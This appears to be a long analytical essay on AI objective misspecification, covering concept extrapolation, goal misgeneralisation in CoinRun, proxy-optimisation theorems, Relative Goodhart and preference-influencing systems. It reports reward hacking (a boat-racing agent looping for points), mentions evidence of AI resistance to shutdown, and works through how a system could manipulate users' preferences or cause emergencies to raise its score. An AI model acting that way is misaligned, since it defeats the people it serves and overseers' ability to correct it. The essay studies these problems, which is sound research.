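In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong says people often mistake concept extrapolation for a way of choosing among extensions of an objective. He thinks generating the right extension may be harder. Suppose a developer trains a system on videos of happy people. If the system has narrowed its objective to either producing more such videos or making actual people happy, most of the problem is already solved, because a person can easily tell it which one is right. Ordinary machine learning usually produces only one extension.

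A system could also produce far too many candidates. Armstrong gives the example of a classifier trained on images of one handwritten digit above another, where the two digits are always the same. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit would also be enough to classify the training images, so hundreds of features are available. Unlabeled images help narrow these down. If many of them show a zero above a one, or the reverse, the system learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the system should consider different candidates.

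A system doesn't need labels for new cases to learn which distinctions are possible, but it does need to encounter those cases or at least be able to predict them. For example, data from patients who feel well but have dangerous heart rhythms would show that a patient can be in danger without feeling ill, but would not settle whether danger or feeling ill should count as an emergency.

Some concepts have only one reasonable extension. For example, a car painted an unfamiliar colour is still a car. Other concepts have several. Armstrong connects temperature, for instance, to both a quantity in modern physics and the sensation of heat that people started from. He also notes that people have extended moral concepts successfully, such as from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. That extension took well over a century of argument, so it better illustrates people revising a concept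 than working out the answer in advance.

### Caution and its limits

When several candidates remain, Armstrong suggests combining them in a way that gives diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose one policy is worth 100 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, while another is worth 40 under both. The first policy has the higher plain average, 50.5 to 40, but the second has the higher sum of logarithms, 7.4 to 4.6. Armstrong's example is how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. Most people have no definite answer, but almost any answer would lead to a world that contains both art and living people.

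This works only if the candidate objectives can be satisfied together. A goal of human flourishing is easy to combine with a goal of making paperclips, because a large enough world has room for both, but hard to combine with a goal of creating suffering.

Filan argues that the same problem can arise with ordinary values. Past data can't rule out that someone who wants a high bank balance will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain (a public record that grows every day) reaches some new length. The two candidate values fit every past observation equally well but are exact opposites in the new situation, so their average there is zero. Armstrong replies that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them, just as scientists ignore the possibility that gravity will reverse tomorrow. He adds that people, if asked, would say they don't want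 their values to behave like this.

Armstrong also argues that odd candidates tend to cancel out. If human life will be worth nothing tomorrow under one candidate and twice as much under another, the average is its present value. But the cancellation depends on which candidates are on the list. A candidate that completely reversed the value would have to be offset by one that tripled it. He concedes that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method". Inverse reward design also needs a sensible set of candidates.

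The system can also ask people questions, ideally ones that distinguish between highly weighted candidate objectives that are hard to satisfy together, such as the two definitions of an emergency. Armstrong considers this a stopgap for current systems, because a much more capable system might be able to predict the answer to each question and could then obtain any objective by choosing what to ask. He expects that such a system would eventually have to rely on its own judgement, with extra caution.

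### CoinRun

The best-known test of these ideas uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always coincided, so agents pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

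Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

More varied training largely prevented the problem. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Both remedies require the developer to know in advance that coins might appear elsewhere.

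Two of the other experiments by Langosco and colleagues are closer to a varying objective. In one, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the developer cared about shape more than colour, which can't be determined from the training data. In the other experiment, an agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Picking up a key was nearly always worthwhile in training but often a waste of time in the test, although the reward for opening a chest never changed.

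Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked on concept extrapolation, claims to have solved the CoinRun problem. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with the training data to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

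The "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. The other version showed a person one image typical of each candidate and asked which was correct. It then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
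|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than the baseline, probably because it was better at avoiding obstacles. The ACE agent did much better, and it went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall at the end. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the ACE agent had extra practice on levels like those in the test. The paper also gives no score for an agent trained on those levels with the true reward, so it is hard to know whether the ACE agent missed the coin in 28% of levels because it still had the wrong goal or because the levels were difficult.

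These are the company's own results, and other researchers can't easily check them because the method is proprietary. The closest outside evidence concerns two published methods, DivDis and D-BAT, which also train several models to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing about unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the performance of such methods is sensitive to model architecture and pretraining. The paper didn't test ACE, but if ACE is similarly sensitive, a developer could get a good list of candidates from one model and a poor one from another.

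CoinRun is also an easier problem than the wristband case. Its designers always knew they wanted the agent to get the coin, so a single choice from a person was enough. In the wristband case, two doctors shown the two definitions of an emergency might well choose differently. The CoinRun experiment therefore tests whether a system can recover an intention that the training data left unclear, but not whether it can extend a concept that people have not settled.

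### What a fixed proxy leaves out

If people revise the proxy themselves, the system doesn't have to extend the concept. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for revising the proxy. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility U increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

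Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy score, so the state could not have been the final one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system as an example. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

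Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the system raises the first two equally and takes resources equally from the other two, the result is as follows.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
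| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy was sensible at first, because revenue and engagement were low and raising them increased total utility. It became a bad proxy once the system had changed the situation, even though people's utility function stayed the same.

A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

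In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth (2026) finds this condition unsatisfactory because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a loss in any particular case, because the missing attributes may reach their minimum before much harm is done. Neth's simpler condition is that some missing attribute is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than at the start. The recommendation example meets this condition if the four attributes start at 5 each, for a utility of 20, because with diversity at zero the other three can add up to at most 17.3.

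### Choosing the proxy again

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people should regularly choose a new proxy, based on what matters most in the current state. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the attribute's value and C measures the use of resources. This is roughly the utility gained by spending a little more of the limited resources on that attribute. In the example, it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the first pair belongs in the proxy. When every attribute is at 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1. If the system has gone on to the third row of the table, the sensitivities have changed places, and the proxy should now consist of diversity and well-being.

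They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility for small enough changes. The result assumes that the system doesn't waste resources, meaning it lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only in order to raise one in the proxy. Without this assumption, a system might destroy a large amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. They also prove that regularly revising the proxy while limiting side effects converges on the best possible state, provided that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the system leaves all the others unchanged.

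The guarantee also requires that the system not change the world much between revisions. Suppose that revenue and engagement each rise by 1 a week in the example. After four weeks, utility is at its maximum of 20, and people who review the system then can stop it or change the proxy. After six weeks, utility is back at its starting value of 16, so reviewers who looked only at the total might conclude that nothing had happened. Within another day or so, diversity and well-being would reach zero.

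Although the model assumes that U never changes, the same procedure could help when it does. Suppose diversity becomes three times as important during an election. With all four attributes at 5, its sensitivity rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and people who recalculated the sensitivities would add diversity to the proxy. The proof of convergence would no longer apply if the objective kept changing, but people would at least be correcting the proxy in the right direction.

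### Measuring, noticing and stopping

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this remedy requires. Any attribute might become the most sensitive one, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how each attribute affects true utility in the current state. For the version of the remedy that reaches the best state, they must also check that the system is keeping the missing attributes constant.

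One answer is that a measurement can be too expensive to make constantly but affordable once every few months. A recommendation system must score millions of choices a day. No company could interview users about each one, but it could survey a few thousand users every quarter and use the results to choose the next proxy. The objection is stronger for attributes that nobody can measure or has thought of. Neth points out that using several proxies together doesn't help with those either.

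Neth prefers a less demanding strategy. People build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop the system if things start to get worse. They then look for a better proxy and repeat the process. They need to know only whether true utility is going up or down, not how much each attribute contributes. The strategy prevents a long decline, but it may never reach the best state, and if the first proxy is bad enough, it may not produce any improvement at all.

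It still depends on people noticing the decline. Neth observes that effects may be delayed and that things can get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, so people may stop a useful system or keep a harmful one. A decline is even harder to notice when the objective varies with context. When a weaker KL penalty made the health assistant's answers worse for emergency callers, the average in training still rose, so anyone who watched only the average would have had no reason to stop. To notice it, the hospital would have to follow up emergency callers separately, which requires knowing who they were.

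People also have to be able to stop using a failing measure. Neth mentions that an institution may have legal or other reasons to continue with it, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. There is some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though Neth notes it is unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks that making systems accept being switched off is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

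### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar problem with incomplete contracts, which don't specify what the parties should do in every situation that could arise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare some of the usual reasons for these gaps with problems in designing an AI's objective, including mistakes with designers' errors, terms that are difficult to enforce with values that are hard to measure, and the cost of thinking through and writing down every case with the cost of engineering. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), arguing that contracts between people work despite the gaps because laws, courts and shared norms supply the missing terms.

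For example, a clinic might hire a nurse to answer the phone and pay her for each call she completes within five minutes. Her contract doesn't cover callers who collapse while speaking. The nurse will stay on the line anyway, because she knows what people expect of nurses and what a court would probably decide if she hung up. A system that maximised the number of calls completed within five minutes would have no such reason to stay.

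This combines the two ways of handling a new context. The nurse extends her instructions herself, as Armstrong wants an AI system to do, and a court can later correct her. The court usually acts after the harm, but people anticipate its decisions and adjust their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggested research on AI systems that could fill the gaps in their objectives as people do, by predicting what the surrounding norms require. This approach should work best where the norms are well established. For the callers with wristbands, the norms may not exist yet, and a system that tried to predict them would again have to choose between the two definitions.

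### Who fills the gap, and when

Developers already revise their objectives. Some revise rubrics during training, as in *MetaRubric*, before the public has used the model, so a bad rubric can do little harm outside the laboratory at that stage. When OpenAI amends its Model Spec to address a case discovered in use, at least one user has already received an answer.

This delay matters more when the harm is hard to reverse. If a recommendation system shows people dull videos for a month, the company can change the proxy with little lasting damage. But if the health assistant gives dosing instructions to someone with a dangerous heart rhythm, a revision next month will be too late for that caller. The developers may never get feedback on the answer, because a caller who dies at home can't rate it.

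The system must still give answers while people are deciding, so revision can't entirely replace extension. For callers with wristbands, each mistaken F loses 30 points and each mistaken R loses 6, so R is the better temporary answer if the chance that such calls are emergencies is above one in six. Having more callers doesn't change that threshold, but it makes settling the question more urgent. With a thousand callers, mistakenly choosing F would lose 30,000 points, and mistakenly choosing R would lose 6,000.

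Armstrong disagrees most with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about what happens as systems become more capable. Armstrong expects people's advice to become less useful, so he wants systems that can eventually extend their objectives without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if people can still change the proxy and the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The evidence for both positions is thin. A company's result in a video game is weak support for letting a system extrapolate moral concepts on its own, and the theorem about revision assumes measurements that people often lack.

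It seems reasonable to let current systems detect a possible split and choose a cautious temporary answer, while people decide how to extend the concept permanently. This works only if the system detects the split before giving its ordinary answer and someone replies while the cautious answer is still acceptable. A hospital could have a doctor on call to decide about the first wristband caller within minutes. A system that makes thousands of consequential decisions in the time it takes a person to read one question would have to wait or extend the concept on its own.

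## Whether one true objective lies behind the contexts

When the doctor on call decides whether a wristband caller counts as an emergency, she may be working out what people wanted all along, or settling a question that had no answer before. The difference matters because Goodhart's law, as usually stated, requires a true objective for the proxy to depart from. Some writers think such an objective exists and merely takes the context into account. Others doubt that people have one, or think the right standard for a system doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

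### One function with more inputs

The simplest position is that a single function u(a, c) of the action a and the context c can describe wants that vary with context. Steiner argues against this position in *Reducing Goodhart*, five online essays on how AI systems could learn human values, and a commenter on the first essay defends it. The commenter would rather eat apples in the environment where humans evolved, Doritos today, and simulated wafers in a future where technology has transformed human life. These changing preferences are harmless if whoever provides the food checks which environment the commenter is in. The commenter requires only that preferences be coherent within each environment and about which environment to be in. If they are, the standard remedies for Goodhart's law still need some modification, which the commenter thinks is feasible.

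The commenter also raises a harder case, in which a person today might want to move to the transformed future, while a distant ancestor would find it frightening and want to be left alone. The commenter considers this an ordinary inconsistency, like wanting an orange whenever one holds an apple and an apple whenever one holds an orange, and says any being with varying preferences would need some technique to resolve such cases. That seems right, but the commenter doesn't supply one.

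Decision theory offers some support for the single function. If someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring a to c whenever they prefer a to b and b to c, a theorem guarantees that some utility function represents those preferences, even if nobody can write it down. Neth objects that the theorem provides very little guidance. An AI system could satisfy all the axioms and still kill everyone, because the axioms do not restrict which outcomes the function ranks highest. Learning a person's preferences is also no easier than learning the function, since the theorem makes the two tasks equivalent.

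### A common scale across contexts

Combining contexts in one function also requires a common scale. Preferences within one context determine a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Such a transformation multiplies every value by the same positive number and adds a constant, which changes none of the person's choices, even between gambles. *All I know is Goodhart* therefore distinguishes a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world, from the class of all functions related to it in this way. A developer who learns people's preferences separately for routine cases and emergencies has two such classes. To average over the contexts, she must pick one function from each class, and the preferences within each context don't determine which.

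In the health example, multiplying all the emergency values by 10 doesn't change any preference within an emergency, but it changes the pooled choice. In the table, as before, 10% of cases are assumed to be emergencies.

| Answer | Routine case | Emergency, original values | Emergency, values × 10 | Pooled value, original | Pooled value, emergencies × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (full dosing instructions) | 10 | −20 | −200 | 7 | −11 |
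| S (short answer) | 6 | 2 | 20 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| R ("seek care now") | 4 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 | 13.6 |

F is still the best answer in routine cases and R in emergencies, but the best single answer changes from F to R. A much smaller factor could also change the best single answer. With a factor of k, F is worth 9 − 2k, S is worth 5.4 + 0.2k and R is worth 3.6 + k. F is best when k is below about 1.6, R is best when k is above 2.25, and S is best in between. A developer who misjudged the relative importance of emergencies by a factor of two would choose the wrong single answer to give everyone.

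Adding a constant to every emergency value, by contrast, would not change the pooled ranking, because all three answers would gain equally. The constant affects only choices about which context to be in.

The developer can estimate the factor for a single person who might one day make either kind of call by asking how common emergencies would have to be before that person wanted the assistant to give everyone S instead of F. F is 4 points better in a routine case and 22 points worse in an emergency, so the answer should be about 15%. If the emergency values were ten times as large, it should be just under 2%. People may not answer such questions reliably, but their answers would still be some evidence about the scale.

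The question is much harder if the routine callers and the emergency callers are different people, because answering it then requires some people to weigh their convenience against other people's lives. Neth points out that anyone who uses a utility function covering several people's well-being assumes that the problem of comparing utility between people has been solved. He sets that problem aside to study proxies.

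An assistant that always recognises the context doesn't need the scale to choose a reply. The hospital would still need the scale to decide whether to spend its budget on better answers for routine callers or on recognising more emergencies.

### People without a utility function

Steiner does not accept that people have coherent preferences even within one environment. If someone is offered Doritos or an apple and says "apple", an observer can update a model of that person's preferences, but only by inferring them from behaviour that is sometimes irrational. Building a large utility function from smaller, local ones only postpones this problem, because the observer still has to infer the smallest functions directly from facts about the person. Unless people act like rational maximisers at that level, the same problem arises there, and there are no smaller functions to build from.

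The same facts can also support several inferences. Two observers may agree about everything a reluctant addict has ever done, yet one models the addict as wanting heroin and the other as not wanting it. More detailed models don't settle the matter, because in a sufficiently detailed model everything a person does counts as what that person wanted, so someone has to choose how to simplify. Steiner thinks the choice should depend on how people want others to model them, which he counts among their meta-preferences. Most addicts who ask for help to quit would presumably reject a model in which they simply want heroin.

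An AI system would have to learn these meta-preferences from people too, and it needs some model of people to start with. Steiner admits that this is circular and that where the system ends up may depend on where it starts, but he finds both acceptable. Both are still awkward in practice, because two developers who started with different models could end up with systems that have different values, each acceptable when judged by that system's own model of people's meta-preferences.

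Another commenter replied that all this shows only that a good description of people's values is hard to find, not that none exists. The commenter also defended the usual framing of Goodhart's law as an argument from the best case: if optimising a proxy is dangerous even when true values exist, their absence makes the situation worse, or at least no easier. Steiner answered that he was mainly opposing the habit of judging an AI system against an "actual" utility function, and that the big question was how to define misalignment without one. The commenter's argument is a good defence of the law as a warning but a weaker defence of remedies, because a remedy that works only in the best case may fail in others.

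### Absolute and relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual version of the law Absolute Goodhart because it compares a system's values with a fixed set of true values. He thinks this version works well for simple failures. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game using the game's score as the reward, and the boat went round in circles collecting the same three bonuses, crashing and on fire, without finishing the race. Under any sensible model of the programmers, they wanted the boat to finish, so calling this their true objective does no harm.

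For harder cases, he proposes Relative Goodhart, which replaces the proxy with one model of what people value, and the true values with other reasonable models, especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. Under this version, making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to others. This is close to Armstrong's model splintering, applied to values. The table shows the same substitution for each of the four mechanisms.

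| Mechanism | With one true objective | With several reasonable models |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy score also selects for the proxy's errors | Choosing a high score under one model also selects for whatever the other models don't share, so they rate the choice lower |
| Extremal | The search reaches states where the proxy no longer tracks the objective | The search reaches states where models that used to agree give different answers |
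| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy without advancing the objective | An intervention satisfies one modelled preference but not another that usually accompanied it |
| Adversarial | Other agents exploit the gap between proxy and objective | Other agents exploit the gap between the model in use and the rest |

A commenter objected to an earlier version of the regressional argument, saying that choosing the highest-rated action is still correct if every rating is equally noisy. Steiner agreed but replied that the noise is usually unequal. Models fitted to the same data tend to agree near the data and diverge elsewhere, so a search for the highest rating tends to end up where they diverge. He therefore sees the regressional and extremal mechanisms as simplified versions of the same mathematics.

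One could also describe all this as a person having many preferences that sometimes conflict, as if the person contained several smaller agents. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person to save several, the preference for saving lives conflicts with the preference against killing. Steiner accepts this wording but thinks it suggests the wrong picture. He imagines something like 10,000 overlapping models instead of a few dozen distinct agents, and most of them would not bargain. For example, people don't resolve the trolley problem with a compromise in which they pull the lever one way for a while and then the other.

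The main advantage of Relative Goodhart is that developers can compare one model with another, whereas they can't compare a model with true values that nobody knows. But the comparison's usefulness depends on which models are included. Models trained on the same pooled ratings would all agree on F, so someone would have to insist that a reasonable model distinguishes emergencies from routine cases. Deciding which models are reasonable would then require much of the same judgment as deciding which values are true.

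### Where preferences stop being valid

Steiner also uses the disagreement between models to define the limits of a preference. He thinks preferences have a "domain of validity", much as Newtonian mechanics is reliable only well below the speed of light. A preference's domain is the set of situations in which many reasonable models of a person more or less agree about what the person wants. Outside this domain, the models disagree about the underlying preference, even if they all predict the same behaviour.

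Steiner illustrates the danger of maximising an average with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average rating is 101.8, so a system that maximised the average would serve this meal over one that all ten models rated 9. Steiner would give more weight to the models with low ratings or penalise disagreement between models, because people generally don't want a system to do something that scores highly on one interpretation of their wishes but badly on the other reasonable ones.

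He argues that this caution makes sense only if the models are not guesses at a single truth. If one of them were correct and nobody knew which, it would be right to update their probabilities by Bayes' rule and take the average. A one-in-ten chance of a meal valued at 1,000 would then be worth having.

This goes too far, because someone who believes in a single truth has other reasons to be cautious. The highest rating among many meals is especially likely to be too high, so a careful Bayesian would reduce it before averaging. Inverse reward design, which assumes one true reward, still chooses the route with the best worst case. The ten models also need a common scale before anyone can average them, just as the two contexts did. But if the rating of 1,000 survived all these corrections, someone who maximised expected utility under a single truth would have to accept the meal, while Steiner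 could still refuse it.

A commenter on the last essay pointed out that sometimes every option leads to an unfamiliar state, particularly if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner concedes that avoiding unfamiliar states could be a serious drawback for anyone who wanted to make very large changes. He doesn't expect a hidden paradise in the strange states where the models disagree, because the idea of a human preference breaks down there. He would want a trustworthy system to consider such states and choose to avoid them. That is sensible advice for a system choosing its own plans, but it doesn't help a hospital whose callers are already wearing the wristbands.

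### Roles and shared norms

The nurse in the earlier contract example stays on the line because people expect that of nurses, not because she has worked out the caller's utility function. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the same should apply to AI systems. They think preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people form them from values, reasons and norms, which a ranking of options leaves out. They propose aligning each system with the normative standards for its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and want those standards to be acceptable to everyone with a stake in the system.

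Joel Leibo and colleagues make a related proposal based on appropriateness. People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant could be wrong for a customer-service agent. They argue that communities maintain standards of appropriateness through conventions and through approval and disapproval, and that these standards differ between communities and change over time. Their proposal doesn't require an underlying objective that every community shares.

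This approach has a practical advantage when contexts vary, because the standards for a pharmacist's assistant and a comedy writer's assistant can each be clear although nobody has put medicine and comedy on a common scale. Many of these standards are also public, in professional codes, court decisions and everyday criticism, so people can dispute them. Written principles for AI systems already draw on roles in this way.

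But norms conflict, sometimes within a single role. A nurse has a duty to keep a caller's information private and may also have a duty to warn someone the caller threatens. When neither duty takes priority in advance, someone has to weigh them, which again raises the problem of a common scale.

Norms can also be unjust. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An assistant that learned what was appropriate from those doctors would have hidden it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer this better than an account based only on existing practice, since patients might well have refused to agree to such a standard. But their answer depends on who takes part in the agreement and what happens when the parties can't agree. People who have no say, such as future patients, could still lose out.

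A defender of the single function can reply that the role is just another input. Neth notes that a utility function can be as complicated as people like and can include concerns such as fairness and justice. u(a, c) would then include a nurse's duties when c includes a nurse. But the notation can represent a great many moral views, so being able to write down such a function doesn't show that its values come from preferences.

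### How little proxy failure requires

Optimising a proxy can do harm even if the true objective is much less definite than a utility function. Neth proves this under two conditions, the second of which assumes less about the true objective than the first. In his example, the world contains an amount of happiness x and an amount of beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

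The recommendation system discussed earlier met a condition Neth calls Actual Balance, which holds when every possible state without diversity is worse than the starting one. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, the present utility is 6 and no state without beauty exceeds 4.25. The condition therefore holds, and optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse. If both start at 2, the present utility is only 4 and the condition fails. Optimising the proxy then improves things slightly, but the result still falls well short of the best state.

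Minimal Balance covers both starting points. It requires only that every state with the highest true utility have some missing feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy drives all the missing features to their minimum, so it can't end in a best state. Neth supports the condition by comparing the features to people dividing a fixed stock of resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. A good settlement would not leave all the unrepresented people with nothing.

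These conditions don't need a common scale. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from better to worse, which can have gaps. Minimal Balance needs only a best state, or several equally good ones. The condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to show that the harm could become arbitrarily large requires more than an ordering. That condition still holds after multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant, but it can fail under other changes that preserve the ordering.

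But an ordering doesn't show how much harm the proxy does. Neth compares the state the proxy leads to with the best state, which gives the ideal loss, and with the present state, which gives the actual loss. In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.4, and the actual loss is about 1.75 if both features start at 3. Replacing each utility u with 1/(1 + e^−u) preserves the order of the states but compresses the values between 0 and 1, and the actual loss becomes about 0.012. Someone who knows only the ordering can conclude that the proxy will do harm, but not whether avoiding the harm justifies the effort of finding a better objective.

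These conditions are weak enough to be useful even to someone who accepts Steiner's view. Suppose the reasonable models of people's values disagree about how much beauty matters, but all of them rank the present above any possible world without beauty. Each model then implies that maximising happiness alone would eventually make things worse, and nobody has to decide which model is right. The conclusion is less secure if some reasonable models value beauty only for the happiness it causes. The proofs also assume that the ordering doesn't change during optimisation, so they cover context-dependent wants only if each state's description includes the context.

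### Practical consequences of the dispute

Much of a developer's work doesn't depend on who is right. The health assistant should give F to a caller it recognises as routine and R to one it recognises as an emergency, whether the goal is to satisfy a single function, to find answers acceptable to many models or to meet the standards of a role. The hospital also has good reason to record outcomes for emergency callers separately.

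Steiner finds uses for several fixed-target remedies. One is quantilization, in which a system picks at random from, say, the best 1% or 20% of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one. This avoids extreme choices but makes the system weak at problems that people find hard. He also thinks limits on side effects can keep a system in familiar situations, but that they prevent little of the harm possible there and give people few ways to express how they want the system to model them.

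The dispute matters more when an answer is unsettled. Suppose nine in ten reasonable models treat wristband callers who feel well as routine cases, and the tenth treats them as emergencies. If each model has equal weight, the average scores are the same as in the training mix. So F has the highest expected value if the models are guesses at one truth and the assistant must answer at once. The worst-case rule, which judges each answer by its score under the least favourable model, still chooses R.

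The dispute also affects whether to keep investigating. If one of the models is correct, learning which one before answering would raise the average from 7 to 10, so the hospital should be willing to pay for research into what people mean by an emergency. If Steiner is right, the research might end with the same nine-to-one split, because there may be nothing further to discover about what people mean. Medical research would still show how dangerous the heart rhythm is, but the hospital would have to decide what to count as an emergency. According to an account based on roles, the hospital should make that decision with the cardiologists, the patients and the night line staff, since the standard would affect them.

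## When the optimiser can influence the context

The hospital's assistant may affect who calls next and in what condition, whatever the hospital decides about the wristband callers. Someone who gets a poor answer on Monday may be seriously ill on Tuesday. The earlier calculations treated the share of emergencies as independent of the assistant's answers. That is reasonable for a single call, but less so for a system that serves the same people for months.

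An objective that takes the context as an input is safe only if the system can't raise its score by changing the context. In the original health example, the best reply scores 10 in both routine cases and emergencies, so an assistant that always gives the best reply has the same average score whatever the mix of callers. Multiplying the emergency scores by ten doesn't change which replies are preferred within an emergency, but the best reply there now scores 100. The assistant's average score is then 10 + 90p, where p is the share of emergencies, so it rises as more callers fall seriously ill.

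Suppose a routine caller who receives full dosing instructions (F) recovers and later calls with another routine question. A caller who receives the short answer (S) has a one-in-ten chance of getting worse and calling back in an emergency. The assistant gives the best reply on the second call.

| First reply | Score on first call | Total for both calls, original values | Total for both calls, emergency values × 10 |
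|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| S | 6 | 16 | 25 |

With the larger values, training on the total favours the worse first answer, because that answer causes emergencies that the assistant then handles well. This happens whenever the best emergency reply is worth more than 50.

Adding a constant to every score in one context, such as emergencies, doesn't change how answers within that context compare. A reward model trained on such comparisons can therefore score one context higher than another for no good reason, and the error can't be detected from the comparisons. This does little harm while the system only chooses answers, but it matters once those answers affect which context comes next.

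Equal scores for the best replies don't guarantee safety either, because the assistant may misread the context. If it mistakes one emergency in ten for a routine case, its average score in emergencies falls from 10 to 7 under the original values. Its average over all callers would then rise if emergency callers went elsewhere.

### Judging a system that changes the judge

Influence is hardest to assess when the context is a person's state of mind, because the system can then change the standard by which the person judges it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a reward R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in cognitive state θ gives to an action a that takes the world from s to s′. Actions can also change θ, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

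In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Showing them turns him into a believer, who values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, leaving him alone for three steps earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone is better, by 20 to 0.

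Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to Bob over three steps, starting from his original state.

| Objective | What judges each step | Choice for Bob | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His preferences at that step | Influence him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | His preferences at the end | Influence him | Ignores his earlier objections |
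| Initial reward | His preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Can lock in the preferences he started with |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving how he would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | His preferences at that step, provided the system doesn't change how they develop | Leave him alone | Often permits little except inaction |
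| Myopic reward | His preferences at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leave him alone | Still allows influence that pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
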